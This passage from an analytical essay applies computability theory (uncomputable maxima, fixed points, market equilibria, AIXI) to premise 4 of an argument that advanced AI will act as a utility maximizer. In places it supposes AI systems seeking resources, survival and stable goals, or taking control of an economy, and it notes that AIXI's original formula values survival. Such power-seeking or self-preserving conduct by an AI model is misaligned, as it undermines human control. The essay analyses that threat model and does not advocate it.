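To illustrate the theorem, Lewis takes whole numbers as the options, with larger numbers better. The menus are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and from {1, ..., j} the agent picks j. Lewis wrongly claims that no program can calculate this choice for every j, because the choice eventually outgrows every computable function. The choice is just j, and the computable function 2j is always larger. A program that receives the menu as a list can read through it, remember the largest number so far, and return that number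 at the end. The same method works for any finite list if a program can compare the options, so Kramer's theorem cannot be extended to Turing machines for the kind of menu that Kramer studied.

Lewis cites a theorem by the mathematician Tibor Radó, but it concerns a different kind of menu. For each n, take all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, and count the 1s that each leaves behind. These counts form a finite menu. Its largest member is 13 for four states and 4,098 for five. For six states, the largest member has too many digits for anyone to write down, and no program can calculate the largest member for every n. Choosing the largest member is easy with Lewis's menus because their options are already listed, but Radó's menus are given only as descriptions.

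No program can find the best option on every described menu, even if each menu has at most two options. For any program M, let the menu contain 0 and, if M halts, the number of steps M takes to halt. Larger numbers are better. A program can check whether a positive number n is on the menu by running M for n steps, and it can easily compare two numbers. But 0 is the best option exactly when M never halts, so a program that found the best option for every M would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

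Many practical problems have this form. For example, a system searching for a proof of a conjecture can submit a valid proof or give up. It can check any candidate proof, but no program can determine for every conjecture whether a proof exists.

This rules out only a single algorithm that finds the best option for every M, since for any particular M some program prints the best option. The best option is also limit computable, because a machine can give 0 as its answer while it runs M and change its answer if M halts.

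Settling for an option within some small epsilon of the best doesn't always help. If the utility of n is n, a program that stops after a million steps could miss an option with a utility of a billion. Bounding utility isn't enough either. If 0 has utility 0 and every positive number has utility 1, no program can always get within 0.9 of the best. But if the utility of a positive number n is 2⁻ⁿ, the program can soon stop, because any option it hasn't checked has very little utility. To guarantee a choice within epsilon of the best here, the program needs a bound on the utility of the options it hasn't checked.

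### Velupillai's undecidability theorem

The most sweeping claim in this literature is a theorem in Velupillai's 2009 paper: "Rational choice, understood as maximizing choice, is undecidable." An earlier theorem in the paper equates a rational agent's decision process with the computation of a suitable Turing machine. The paper's proof of undecidability is one sentence, which gives the method (showing by construction that preference orderings are undecidable) and refers to the book *Computable Economics* for the details.

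A problem is undecidable only in relation to a class of cases. If the agent can be any Turing machine, then unsurprisingly no single algorithm can determine what every such agent prefers, since Rice's theorem has similar consequences. A particular agent may still be able to choose its best option. For example, a chess program that scores each legal move with a fraction can always identify the highest score. A referee asked Velupillai why rational choice should correspond to all Turing machines rather than a smaller class, such as those that finish in polynomial time. Velupillai called the point important and said that other writings dealt with it. The choice of class matters because a question that is undecidable for all programs can be decidable for a smaller class. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program stops, but every program with a built-in step limit does.

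Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, defines an optimization problem in a way that fits machines better. One program decides whether a candidate is allowed, and another computes its value. The menu built from M fits this definition, and it shows that both programs can exist even if no program can always find the best candidate. Velupillai instead illustrates the definition with integer programming, the problem of optimizing a weighted sum of whole numbers under constraints.

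The same paper has a theorem called "nonmaximum rational choice" about dynamical systems capable of universal computation, meaning systems that can imitate any Turing machine. According to the theorem, their behaviour cannot "in any 'useful sense'" be related to optimization as economists understand it. If this means that a universal computer cannot maximize, it is false, because such a computer can run a program that returns the largest number on a list. If it means only that universal computers do not maximize in general, it leaves open whether a particular AI system does.

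Velupillai quotes a 2000 letter in which Herbert Simon called Turing computability "an outer boundary" on rationality. Tighter boundaries come from how long calculations take and from what people actually manage in experiments, and Simon thought that most everyday decisions are too complex to solve exactly even within those. He was pleased to see the outer boundary defended, but expected an agent to reach the tighter ones first.

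Even with only two options, no program can always choose the better one if the payoffs are hard enough to work out. The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* describes an agent that must answer YES or NO to whether a certain program stops, with a higher payoff for the correct answer. A perfectly rational agent would always answer correctly, so the post concludes that rationality requires computing power beyond any Turing machine.

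This conclusion relies on logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Expected utility depends on the agent's own probabilities. If a machine assigns a 30 per cent probability to the program stopping, it maximizes expected utility by answering NO, even if that turns out to be wrong. Whether a program can have suitable probabilities for such questions is a problem about belief, separate from picking the better of two options once their expected utilities are known.

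### A utility function with no computable maximum

In all the examples so far, each single menu may still have a computable best option. When quantities are real numbers, a menu can lack one. Richter and Wong point to examples published by the logician Georg Kreisel in 1958, in which a computable utility function has no computable maximizer on a budget set, the set of bundles a consumer can afford.

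A standard technique from computable analysis produces such an example. Suppose a consumer can afford any amount between 0 and 1 of a single good.

1. Number all programs from 1 upwards, run them in parallel, and ask program n for a number to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺³⁾. If it answers with a fraction, draw an interval around the fraction that extends 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ to each side.
2. Every computable amount lies inside at least one interval, because some program computes it. But the lengths of the intervals add up to at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which is 1/2. They therefore cannot cover all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and the numbers they miss are all uncomputable.
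3. Let the utility of every amount start at 0. For the kth interval that the search finds, each amount inside it loses 2⁻ᵏ times its distance from the nearer end of the interval.

A program can compute this utility function, because the first k intervals determine the utility of any amount to within 2⁻ᵏ. The utility is 0 at the amounts that the intervals miss, and negative at every computable amount. The best amounts therefore exist, but no program can compute any of them. If the consumer can buy only computable amounts, as Richter and Wong assume, there is no best purchase, because some other computable amount is always better.

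### Grid search

In this example a near-best purchase is still easy to find. The losses are small enough that the difference in utility between two amounts is never greater than the distance between them. A program can therefore test the 1,001 amounts 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Any best amount is within 0.0005 of one of these, so that amount's utility is within 0.0005 of the maximum. The program calculates each utility to within 0.0002 and picks the amount with the highest estimate. Errors in the estimates can lower the utility of its choice by at most another 0.0004, so the total shortfall is at most 0.0009. Testing more closely spaced amounts and estimating their utilities more accurately can make this shortfall as small as desired.

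The same method works for several goods if the budget set is bounded and the utility function is effectively uniformly continuous. This means that a program can calculate, for any epsilon, a distance such that two bundles closer together than that never differ in utility by more than epsilon. The program uses this distance to decide how fine the grid should be. Without it, the utility function might have a spike so narrow that it fits between the grid points, and the program would have no way to know. (The number of grid points also grows very quickly with the number of goods, so a computable search can still take far too long.)

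This condition is an extra assumption only under some definitions of a computable function. If the function is defined at every real number, computable or not, the condition holds on any closed and bounded budget set. Under the Russian definition, which Richter and Wong use, the condition can fail. If the utility function also grows without bound on that set, no purchase is close to the best.

In *What Can Economists Compute?*, Richter and Wong (1999) give a general algorithm that approximates maximizers, but show that no general method can also guarantee how close its approximations are. A machine using such an algorithm may already have a good enough answer but has no way to check, much as a machine waiting for M to halt can't determine whether it will.

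### How quasiconcavity restores a best choice

Economists often assume that utility functions are quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Richter and Wong proved that every computable, quasiconcave utility function has a computable maximizer on every budget set with positive computable prices and income. Their result does not require effective uniform continuity. The utility function built from intervals doesn't contradict this result, because it rises and falls repeatedly and so is not quasiconcave.

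In their proof, Richter and Wong consider all affordable bundles above a certain level of utility, and then raise that level towards the maximum. If the set of remaining bundles does not shrink to a single point, the amount of some good can vary among the best bundles. With only one good, the best amounts then include an interval, which must contain a fraction, and a program can compute any fraction. With more goods, they fix the amount of one good at a suitable fraction and repeat the argument for the others.

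If the set shrinks to a point, an algorithm can compute that point. To do so, it must locate all the bundles above a given level by testing only finitely many. It first finds a small cluster of bundles above the level. If some other bundle z is also above the level, then by quasiconcavity so is every mixture of z with a bundle in the cluster. These mixtures form a cone that narrows towards z, and a fine enough grid has a point inside the cone and close to z. The grid therefore can't miss a good bundle in an isolated spike, a risk that effective uniform continuity rules out in an ordinary grid search.

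The proof doesn't show how to tell which of the two cases applies, so it doesn't give one algorithm that works for every budget. But if each budget has exactly one best bundle, Richter and Wong's algorithm can calculate it from the prices and the income, so the consumer's demand function is computable. *Computable Demand* (Richter and Wong, 2000) contrasts this with the negative results of other approaches, and adds a procedure for approximating the set of best bundles when there may be several.

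Quasiconcavity is a reasonable assumption about shopping but often a poor one about a machine's plans. A self-driving car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes hits the obstacle. Many options, such as proofs and computer programs, can't be averaged. A machine choosing among these needs another way to limit how much better the options it hasn't examined could be.

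### How close premise 4 can bring a machine to the ideal

No program can choose the best option from every menu that someone can describe, and faster hardware will not change this. A defender of the utility-maximizer argument therefore has to give up the ideal of an agent that always chooses the best option. But a program can find the best option in any finite list if the expected utilities are fractions. It can also get within any chosen margin of the best when it can put an upper limit on the value of the options it hasn't examined, as in a grid search over a function with known continuity. In these cases, the computability results do little to weaken premise 4.

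The premise is harder to defend for open-ended searches. A machine looking for a proof, a new design or a flaw in some software often has no such limit, so neither the machine nor its designers can be sure that its choice is close to the best available. More computing power still helps. If the machine can compare options exactly and keeps the best one it has found, a longer search never leaves it worse off, and if the list it is working through contains a best option, it will eventually reach that option. Its rivals are programs too, so none of them can reliably find every option the machine misses, although one that searches longer may find some. This fits Omohundro's view that competition penalizes a weakness only if some competitor already exploits it.

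None of the economists discussed here applied these theorems to advanced AI, so these consequences for premise 4 are inferences from their work. In open-ended searches, there is no general guarantee that the machine's choices are nearly optimal, so defenders of the premise have to show that even a machine that searches for a while and takes the best option it has found would have reason to seek resources, survival and stable goals.

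## Uncomputable market equilibrium and its relevance to a single agent

A shopper looking for the best affordable bundle takes prices as given. General equilibrium theory has to explain the prices themselves, which must make the plans of all buyers and sellers compatible. Computability theory raises its most serious problem for economics here, because some economies have equilibrium prices but none that a program can compute. How much this matters for the utility-maximizer argument depends on whether an advanced AI system is more like a shopper or a market.

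### Equilibrium prices as fixed points

In an exchange economy, each consumer owns some goods, sells them at the going prices, and spends the income on the best bundle they can afford. Excess demand for a good is the total amount consumers want minus the total amount they own. Only relative prices matter, so economists scale prices to add up to 1. If consumers spend all their income, the value of excess demand, summed over all goods, is zero at any prices (Walras' law). At an equilibrium, no good has positive excess demand.

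In 1954, Lionel McKenzie and, separately, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that market equilibria exist under general conditions. Such proofs use fixed-point theorems. L. E. J. Brouwer proved the basic one, which is that any continuous function f from a filled triangle, square or similar solid shape into itself has a point x where f(x) = x.

Consider a rule that raises each price by the excess demand for that good, if positive, and then rescales the prices to add up to 1. By Brouwer's theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. Suppose a good had positive excess demand at those prices. The rescaling would then lower every positive price that the rule had not raised, so for the prices to stay unchanged, every good with a positive price would need positive excess demand. The total value of excess demand would then be positive, contradicting Walras' law.

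Hirofumi Uzawa proved the converse in 1962: if every continuous excess demand function that obeys Walras' law has an equilibrium, Brouwer's theorem follows. Given any continuous f that turns prices into prices, Uzawa defined the excess demand function

X(p) = f(p) − μ(p)p, where μ(p) = p·f(p) / p·p.

This choice of μ(p) makes p·X(p) zero, as Walras' law requires. At an equilibrium, any good with a positive price has zero excess demand, and any good with a zero price has a zero component in f(p). Thus f(p) = μ(p)p. Since the components of f(p) and of p each sum to 1, μ(p) is 1 and p is a fixed point of f. Finding equilibria for all such excess demand functions is therefore at least as hard as finding fixed points.

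Maćkowiak (2011), in *Some Equivalents of Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem*, points out that Uzawa's function is only a formula, and that nobody had shown it could arise from consumers who always want more of every good. Maćkowiak fills this gap in the economics with a theorem by Andreu Mas-Colell, which shows that for any suitable excess demand function there is an economy of such consumers with exactly the same equilibrium prices.

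### Computable functions with no computable fixed point

Every computable function from a line segment to itself has a computable fixed point. A program can look for one by repeatedly halving the segment. If the function moves the midpoint to the right, some fixed point lies to the right, and likewise for the left. The program can fail to choose a half only if the function leaves a midpoint where it is, but then that midpoint is a fixed point, and it is computable because it is a fraction.

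This argument fails in a square. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, explains two constructions, which V. P. Orevkov published in 1963 and Günter Baigger in 1985. Like the utility function with no computable maximum, both begin with intervals that cover every computable number between 0 and 1 but miss some uncomputable ones. Here the intervals meet only at their endpoints. Pairing them in every possible way gives a list of rectangles that covers every computable point of the square.

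Orevkov used the Russian definition, under which a function needs values only at computable points:

1. A program goes through the rectangles in order and maps each one onto the outer edge of the square. It leaves points on that edge in place and makes each new rectangle agree with its neighbours.
2. To find where a given point goes, the program calculates the point more and more precisely until it can confirm that the point lies inside the region covered so far.
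3. The program then turns the result by 90 degrees. Every computable point now lands on the edge, so only an edge point could be fixed, but the turn moves every edge point.

No continuous function can map the whole square onto its edge while keeping every point on the edge fixed, just as nobody can push a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it. Orevkov's function gets around this because it tears the square only at uncomputable points, where the function is undefined.

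Baigger's function is defined and continuous at every point of the square:

1. At stage n, take the rectangles formed from the first n intervals, and find the lowest point on the square's diagonal that they leave uncovered. This is the target.
2. Move every point well inside the covered region slightly towards the target, and leave the other points where they are.
3. At the next stage, extend the motion to the larger region, turning its direction gradually towards the new target. Deep inside the old region, change nothing.

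A program can compute the function that these stages approach. Every computable point is eventually well inside the covered region, so the function moves it. The targets climb the diagonal towards a fixed point (v, v), where v is uncomputable. It is limit computable because the targets approach it, but no program can work out how close they are. The construction needs two dimensions so that the motion can turn gradually. Along a line, the motion could only reverse direction by passing through zero, which would create a fixed point.

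Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) showed in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* that, in two or more dimensions, finding a fixed point of a given continuous function is exactly as hard as finding an endless path through an infinite tree that splits into at most two branches at each step. Stephen Kleene had shown that, for some of these trees, a program can describe the tree but no program can follow any endless path through it.

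Potgieter notes that Baigger's function has no isolated fixed points. It cannot have any, because a program could find them. If a small square contains only one fixed point of a computable function, the program can divide the square into ever smaller cells and discard each cell once it confirms that the function moves every point in it. *Brouwer's fixed point theorem with sequentially at most one fixed point* (2011) gives a related constructive proof for functions that satisfy a strong form of uniqueness.

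### An economy that no computable prices can clear

*Non-computability of competitive equilibrium* (Wong and Richter, 1999) uses these constructions to produce an exchange economy in which every component is computable but no equilibrium is. The proof combines a computable function that has no computable fixed point with a computable version of the theorem that suitable consumers can generate a given excess demand function. If the consumers in this economy can use only computable prices, demand will exceed supply for at least one good at any prices they try.

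Each consumer can still choose perfectly well, because Richter and Wong's positive results on utility and demand still apply. The two welfare theorems also hold. The first is that every equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. The second is that suitable prices can support any efficient allocation as an equilibrium once the goods have been redistributed. Neither theorem guarantees an equilibrium from the goods people start with, so both can hold in an economy that has none.

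Richter and Wong also consider a world in which people can use any number they can define, computable or not, and equilibria exist again in that world. Baigger's v is definable but not computable, since "the limit of the targets" defines it exactly but no program can produce its digits.

Economies without a computable equilibrium are probably unusual. Debreu proved in 1970 that, outside a negligible set of cases, an economy with smooth demand has only finitely many equilibria. Each equilibrium is then isolated, so if demand is computable at all real prices, a program can find it by dividing a region of prices into smaller and smaller cells and discarding those it can show contain no equilibrium. But the program must start in a region that contains only one equilibrium, and there is no general method for finding such a region.

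### Velupillai's argument from the halting problem

Velupillai (2004) draws a more sweeping conclusion in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in Economics*, calling the constructive content of applied general equilibrium models "vacuous". The main argument concerns Uzawa's formula and appears in *The Foundations of Computable General Equilibrium Theory* (Velupillai 2005) and again in Velupillai's 2009 paper. The theorem is that no algorithm can determine the equilibrium of X for an arbitrary continuous f. The printed proof assumes that such an algorithm exists, infers that "its halting configurations are decidable", and concludes that this contradicts the unsolvability of the halting problem.

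This argument falls short of a full reduction, which would start with an arbitrary program M and build a function f whose equilibrium reveals whether M stops. Neither paper gives this construction, and without it there is no contradiction, because an algorithm that always stops on its own inputs need not solve the halting problem. The conclusion is still correct, because an algorithm that worked for every f would have to work for Baigger's function, which has no computable fixed point.

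Two goods are enough for a complete argument against a uniform algorithm. Let the price of bread be x and the price of wine 1 − x. Suppose excess demand for bread falls to r as x rises to 0.4, stays at r until x is 0.6, and then falls again. If r is 0, every price from 0.4 to 0.6 is an equilibrium. If r is slightly positive, the only equilibrium is just above 0.6, and if r is slightly negative, it is just below 0.4.

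Suppose an algorithm could always find an equilibrium price to within 0.05. A program could then define such an economy and run the algorithm on it, much as the program D in the halting problem runs on its own text. The program keeps r at 0 until the algorithm answers at step n. It then sets r to 2⁻ⁿ if the answer is below 0.5, and to −2⁻ⁿ otherwise. Either way, the true equilibrium is more than 0.1 away from the answer, so no such algorithm exists. Each of these economies still has a computable equilibrium, because its prices lie on a line.

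In another argument, Velupillai restricts prices and quantities to whole numbers or fractions, so that finding an equilibrium means solving a polynomial equation. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Velupillai's paper doesn't show that consumers could generate the equations needed for this proof, so this argument also doesn't connect the mathematical result to markets.

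Velupillai concedes that approximating an equilibrium is the "more empirically relevant question", but leaves it aside for lack of space.

### Prices that almost clear the market

The economist Herbert Scarf developed a method for approximating fixed points that builds on a lemma by Emanuel Sperner. With three goods, the possible prices form a triangle, and the method works as follows:

1. Divide the triangle into many small ones.
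2. Label each corner of each small triangle with the number of a good that has a positive price there and whose price f does not raise. There is always such a good, because prices add up to 1 both before and after f acts.
3. Start on the outer edge where good 3 is free, and enter a small triangle through a side with labels 1 and 2.
4. If the third corner has label 3, stop. If not, exactly one other side has labels 1 and 2, so leave through that side and repeat.

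The path never visits a triangle twice. A path can lead back out through the outer edge, but that edge has an odd number of sides with labels 1 and 2, so at least one path that enters there ends in a triangle with all three labels. If the triangles are small enough, f raises no price by much anywhere in this triangle. Since prices add up to 1, f can't lower any price by much either.

Velupillai quotes Scarf's warning that there is no assurance that the result "contains or is even close to a true fixed point". *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) distinguishes a weak approximation, which is a point that the function moves by at most epsilon, from a strong approximation, which is a point within epsilon of a true solution.

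The bread economy shows how different these can be. If r is 0.0001, a bread price of 0.4 leaves an excess demand of only 0.0001, but the equilibrium price is 0.6001. At the equilibrium price, a baker can trade a loaf for about one and a half bottles of wine, more than twice the two thirds of a bottle it buys at 0.4.

Prices at which markets almost clear may be all that traders need, so Velupillai goes too far in arguing that Scarf's result has no theoretically meaningful connection with the equilibrium. Richter and Wong's general algorithm for approximating maximizers also works for equilibrium prices, again without any guarantee of how close its estimates are. There is no guarantee because no finite amount of calculation can rule out a tiny excess demand that shifts the equilibrium a long way, as the program that changes r after the algorithm answers illustrates.

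### The time needed to find approximate prices

Scarf's method can take a very long time, because the number of small pieces grows exponentially with the number of goods. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou introduced a class of problems, PPAD, in which a solution lies at the end of a path like Scarf's. A short program gives the next step from any point, and one end of the path is known, so there must be another end. The class includes Sperner's problem and the search for approximate fixed points, as *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009) recounts.

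All these problems are computable, since a program can follow the path to its end. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for several standard kinds of market. *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis, 2012) covers utilities with a constant elasticity of substitution, a family that economists often use. It shows that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete (both PPAD-hard and in PPAD) when the parameter ρ is any constant below −1, which makes the goods poor substitutes for each other.

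Accepting a larger error does not always make an equilibrium easier to find. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (2026) proves that finding an epsilon-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every epsilon below 1/11 when each buyer's utility is a sum of separate amounts for each good, with diminishing returns. Earlier work had proved this for exchange markets, but only with an unknown and extremely small epsilon.

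These results assume that buyers optimize exactly. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) allows them to choose bundles that fall short of optimal by a small margin. Hardness then depends on an unproved conjecture if the margin is fixed, but not if it has to shrink as the market grows. Approximate optimization may be the more relevant case for markets of machines, which can at best come close to optimal choices.

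PPAD-hardness also concerns the worst cases in a class of problems. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), for instance, reports a fast approximation method for exchange markets with linear utilities.

### A single agent has no prices to reconcile

None of the four premises of the utility-maximizer argument requires markets to clear. Premise 1 relies on competition, but a rival can exploit an incoherent agent whenever the two can trade, even if the rest of the market is not in equilibrium. The other premises concern what one agent would choose. In this respect the agent is like a consumer in Wong and Richter's economy, where every consumer is computable.

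There is also a mathematical reason why the result doesn't carry over to one agent. A single rational consumer satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference: if they choose x when they could afford y, they never choose y when they could afford x. *Existence of Equilibrium Prices* (2018) lists this axiom among the stronger assumptions that let economists prove, without a fixed-point theorem, that equilibria exist. The combined demand of several consumers can violate the axiom even if each consumer satisfies it. The difficulty therefore seems to come from combining agents with different preferences, though Wong and Richter do not draw this inference themselves.

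### AI forecasts that depend on equilibrium

Some claims about AI do concern many agents. Someone might predict that trade among AI systems will settle on prices that balance the supply and demand for computing power, or use an equilibrium model to forecast human wages in an economy with many AI workers. An uncomputable equilibrium does not prevent such markets from almost clearing. But very different prices may almost clear the same market, so a forecast that most workers will find jobs is safer than a forecast of their wages.

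PPAD-hardness is another reason to doubt that large markets get close to equilibrium in a reasonable time. *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?* raises this doubt about ordinary markets. If consumers want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the time needed by the fastest known methods for finding an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of goods.

Markets may not need to solve this problem. Equitable Growth's *Must-read* quotes the abstract of a 2005 paper by Robert Axtell, who models trade as many exchanges within small, temporary groups. This process is always stable, but the same good can sell at different prices, trading redistributes wealth, and the outcome depends on the order of the trades. If AI systems traded like this, an equilibrium model could be badly wrong about which of them ended up with the most resources.

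Bargaining over a joint plan can be simpler. Under a standard rule by John Nash, two parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. This is a maximization problem, so it faces the same computability limits as a single agent's choices.

Nguyen (2024), in *The Incompleteness of Central Planning*, argues for a much wider limit, that no machine could compute a plan for a whole economy even with all the relevant information. This would presumably apply to an AI system that had taken control of an economy. The argument relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and on the claim that human minds can outdo any machine. But Gödel himself, in a passage Nguyen quotes, concluded only that either the mind surpasses all machines or there are mathematical questions it cannot decide. A planner with one utility function also doesn't need equilibrium prices, because it can search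 directly for a good allocation, and a near-optimal plan may be enough for its purposes.

The case for a wider reading is better when the AI system is a collection of agents. A developer might build one from components with different goals that trade computing time in an internal market. That market could lack a computable equilibrium, but the theorem about excess demand is a bigger problem for the utility-maximizer argument. Groups of maximizers can generate almost any continuous excess demand function that obeys Walras' law. So the system need not choose like a single maximizer even if every component is coherent, and premise 2 may hold for the components but not for the system.

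Competition could still push such a system towards a single goal, since outsiders may be able to exploit its inconsistent choices. Even if the system had no single goal, premise 3 would apply to each component. The components might all support gathering more resources for the system while competing over how to use them.

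## Uncomputable belief and planning in AIXI

An agent that faces no market still has to decide what to believe. The chess robot knew how often each opening wins, but a machine in an unfamiliar world has to work out such probabilities from what it observes. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its world, learns from experience and maximizes expected reward. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so AIXI is a good test of premise 4, the claim that real machines will come close enough to the ideal.

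### Solomonoff induction

AIXI's beliefs come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and gives shorter programs more weight. If the observations so far form a string x of 0s and 1s, their probability is

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. This is the chance that a computer would output x first if coin tosses supplied its program, since any particular three-bit program comes up with probability 1/8. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x). Programs that have made a wrong prediction drop out of both sums, and the rest keep their relative weights.

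The method needs few observations. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Basing the weights on a different programming language changes this bound only by a constant.

### AIXI with three programs

An agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees. In AIXI, each program therefore takes the agent's actions as input and answers each one with a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Let h be the history of actions and percepts so far, and let w(h) be the total weight of the programs that would have given those percepts in response to those actions. The value of a history is

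V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ [w(hae) / w(h)] · [r(e) + V(hae)],

where hae is h followed by action a and percept e, and r(e) is the reward in e. The fraction is the probability of e after a. The sum averages over what might happen next, and V(hae) assumes that the agent will choose equally well at every later step. V is 0 at the end of the agent's lifetime. AIXI takes the action that gives the maximum.

Suppose there are only three programs, and the agent presses a left or a right button in each of ten rounds.

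| Program | Length | Left button | Right button | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | Pays 0.5 | Pays 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 bits | Pays 0.5 | Pays 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 bits | Pays 0.5 until the agent presses right, then 0 forever | Pays 0 | 0.2 |

Pressing left every time earns 5 points under all three programs. Pressing right in the first round earns 0.4 points on average. If it earns 1 point, only program B fits, and the agent keeps pressing right. If it earns nothing, the agent rules out B, raises A's share to 2/3 and C's to 1/3, and goes back to pressing left. Each of the nine later rounds earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6 points on average, which brings the total to 5.8, so the agent presses right in the first round. If there were only one round, it would press left, because it would have no later rounds in which to use what it learned.

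### Why no program can compute the mixture

AIXI uses all programs instead of three. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running every program in parallel and adding 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ when a program p outputs x. As with Chaitin's constant, no program can calculate how much weight remains to be added.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof that no other method works either. Slightly adapted to allow for rounding errors, it runs as follows:

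1. Suppose a program could calculate M to any precision. Another program could then use it to output, at every step, a digit that M considers at most 60 per cent likely. There is always such a digit, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to at most 1.
2. After t digits, M gives the whole output a probability of at most 0.6ᵗ, which shrinks towards 0.
3. If the second program is n bits long, its own weight keeps this probability at 2⁻ⁿ or higher forever. For a program of 1,000 bits, 0.6ᵗ falls below that level at the 1,357th digit, which is a contradiction.

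The same argument shows that for any computable prediction method, some program outputs a sequence that the method gets wrong every time. That program contains a copy of the method, so the argument doesn't rule out a machine that can learn every sequence much simpler than itself.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar construction to prove that AIXI isn't computable. If it were, an environment could run a copy of AIXI, give no reward while the agent does what the copy does, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing as before. But this environment has some weight in AIXI's mixture, and its predictions have never failed, so the expected value of deviating is always at least that weight. AIXI would therefore eventually have to deviate from its own behaviour, which is impossible.

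### How far from computable is AIXI?

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. Their main results are:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime, or with their revised definition for an infinite one | Uncomputable, and at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
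| AIXI with Hutter's original definition for an infinite lifetime | Not limit computable for some choices of programming language | Not limit computable for some choices of programming language |

A function is at most one level above limit computable if a program with a device that solves the halting problem could approach it in the same way. When their lifetime is infinite, all these agents discount later rewards so that the total stays finite.

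Exact optimality is harder because of ties. If two actions have the same value, a program's estimates of both values converge, but which estimate is higher can keep changing forever, so the program may never settle on an action. An epsilon-optimal agent can avoid this by switching only when the other action's estimate is higher by a fixed margin.

The original definition causes a separate problem because it counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, which Leike and Hutter informally interpret as the end of the environment. They describe a choice between an action that gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, and one that gives a tiny reward once and then zero reward forever. The original agent chooses the tiny reward, while the revised agent chooses the reward of 1. The original agent values survival for its own sake only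 because of how Hutter wrote the formula.

Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their summary that AIXI is not limit computable. Their proof covers only the original definition with an infinite lifetime, and it uses specially designed programming languages. It leaves open whether the exact version of the revised agent is limit computable.

### Acting before the guesses settle

A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm. Its designers can stop the calculation at any point and use the current answer, but they can't always tell whether that answer is final. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, adds that AIXI's answers converge extremely slowly.

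Leike and Hutter construct a case where this matters even for an epsilon-optimal agent. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A risky action gives 1 per step if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment eventually ends. An agent that places most of its belief in this environment must solve the halting problem to choose well. The anytime algorithm recommends the safe action until the program halts, then switches to the risky one. An agent that must act after an hour takes the safe action for every program still running, and loses half the available reward whenever one of them would have halted later.

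More computing time can also make a prediction temporarily worse. Each prediction is a ratio of two sums that a computer approximates from below. If one sum grows proportionally faster than the other, the ratio can move away from its final value before converging to it.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any chosen margin, some computable policy scores within that margin of AIXI. Suppose each step's reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before. The first 459 steps then carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight, so a program needs only a table of AIXI's first 459 actions for every possible series of percepts, and can do anything after that. With two possible percepts per step, the table has about 10¹³⁸ entries. Each table is computable because it is finite, but no single algorithm can produce the tables for every margin, because it would then compute AIXI.

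### AIXItl and its running time

Hutter also designed a computable relative, AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Each of these programs proposes actions and estimates how much reward it will earn. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before it acts, it goes through all strings of a certain length and picks out those that prove, for some program, that the program never overestimates its own expected reward. It keeps those programs.
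2. In each round, it runs every program on this list for up to t steps.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

By these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits whose estimate has a short enough proof. It excludes good programs whose estimates have only longer proofs or none.

AIXItl is computable but too slow to use. Each action takes about 2ˡ × t steps, and the initial search for proofs usually takes much longer. If l is 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, and every program needs only one step, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second takes about 40,000 years per action.

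### The choice of prior

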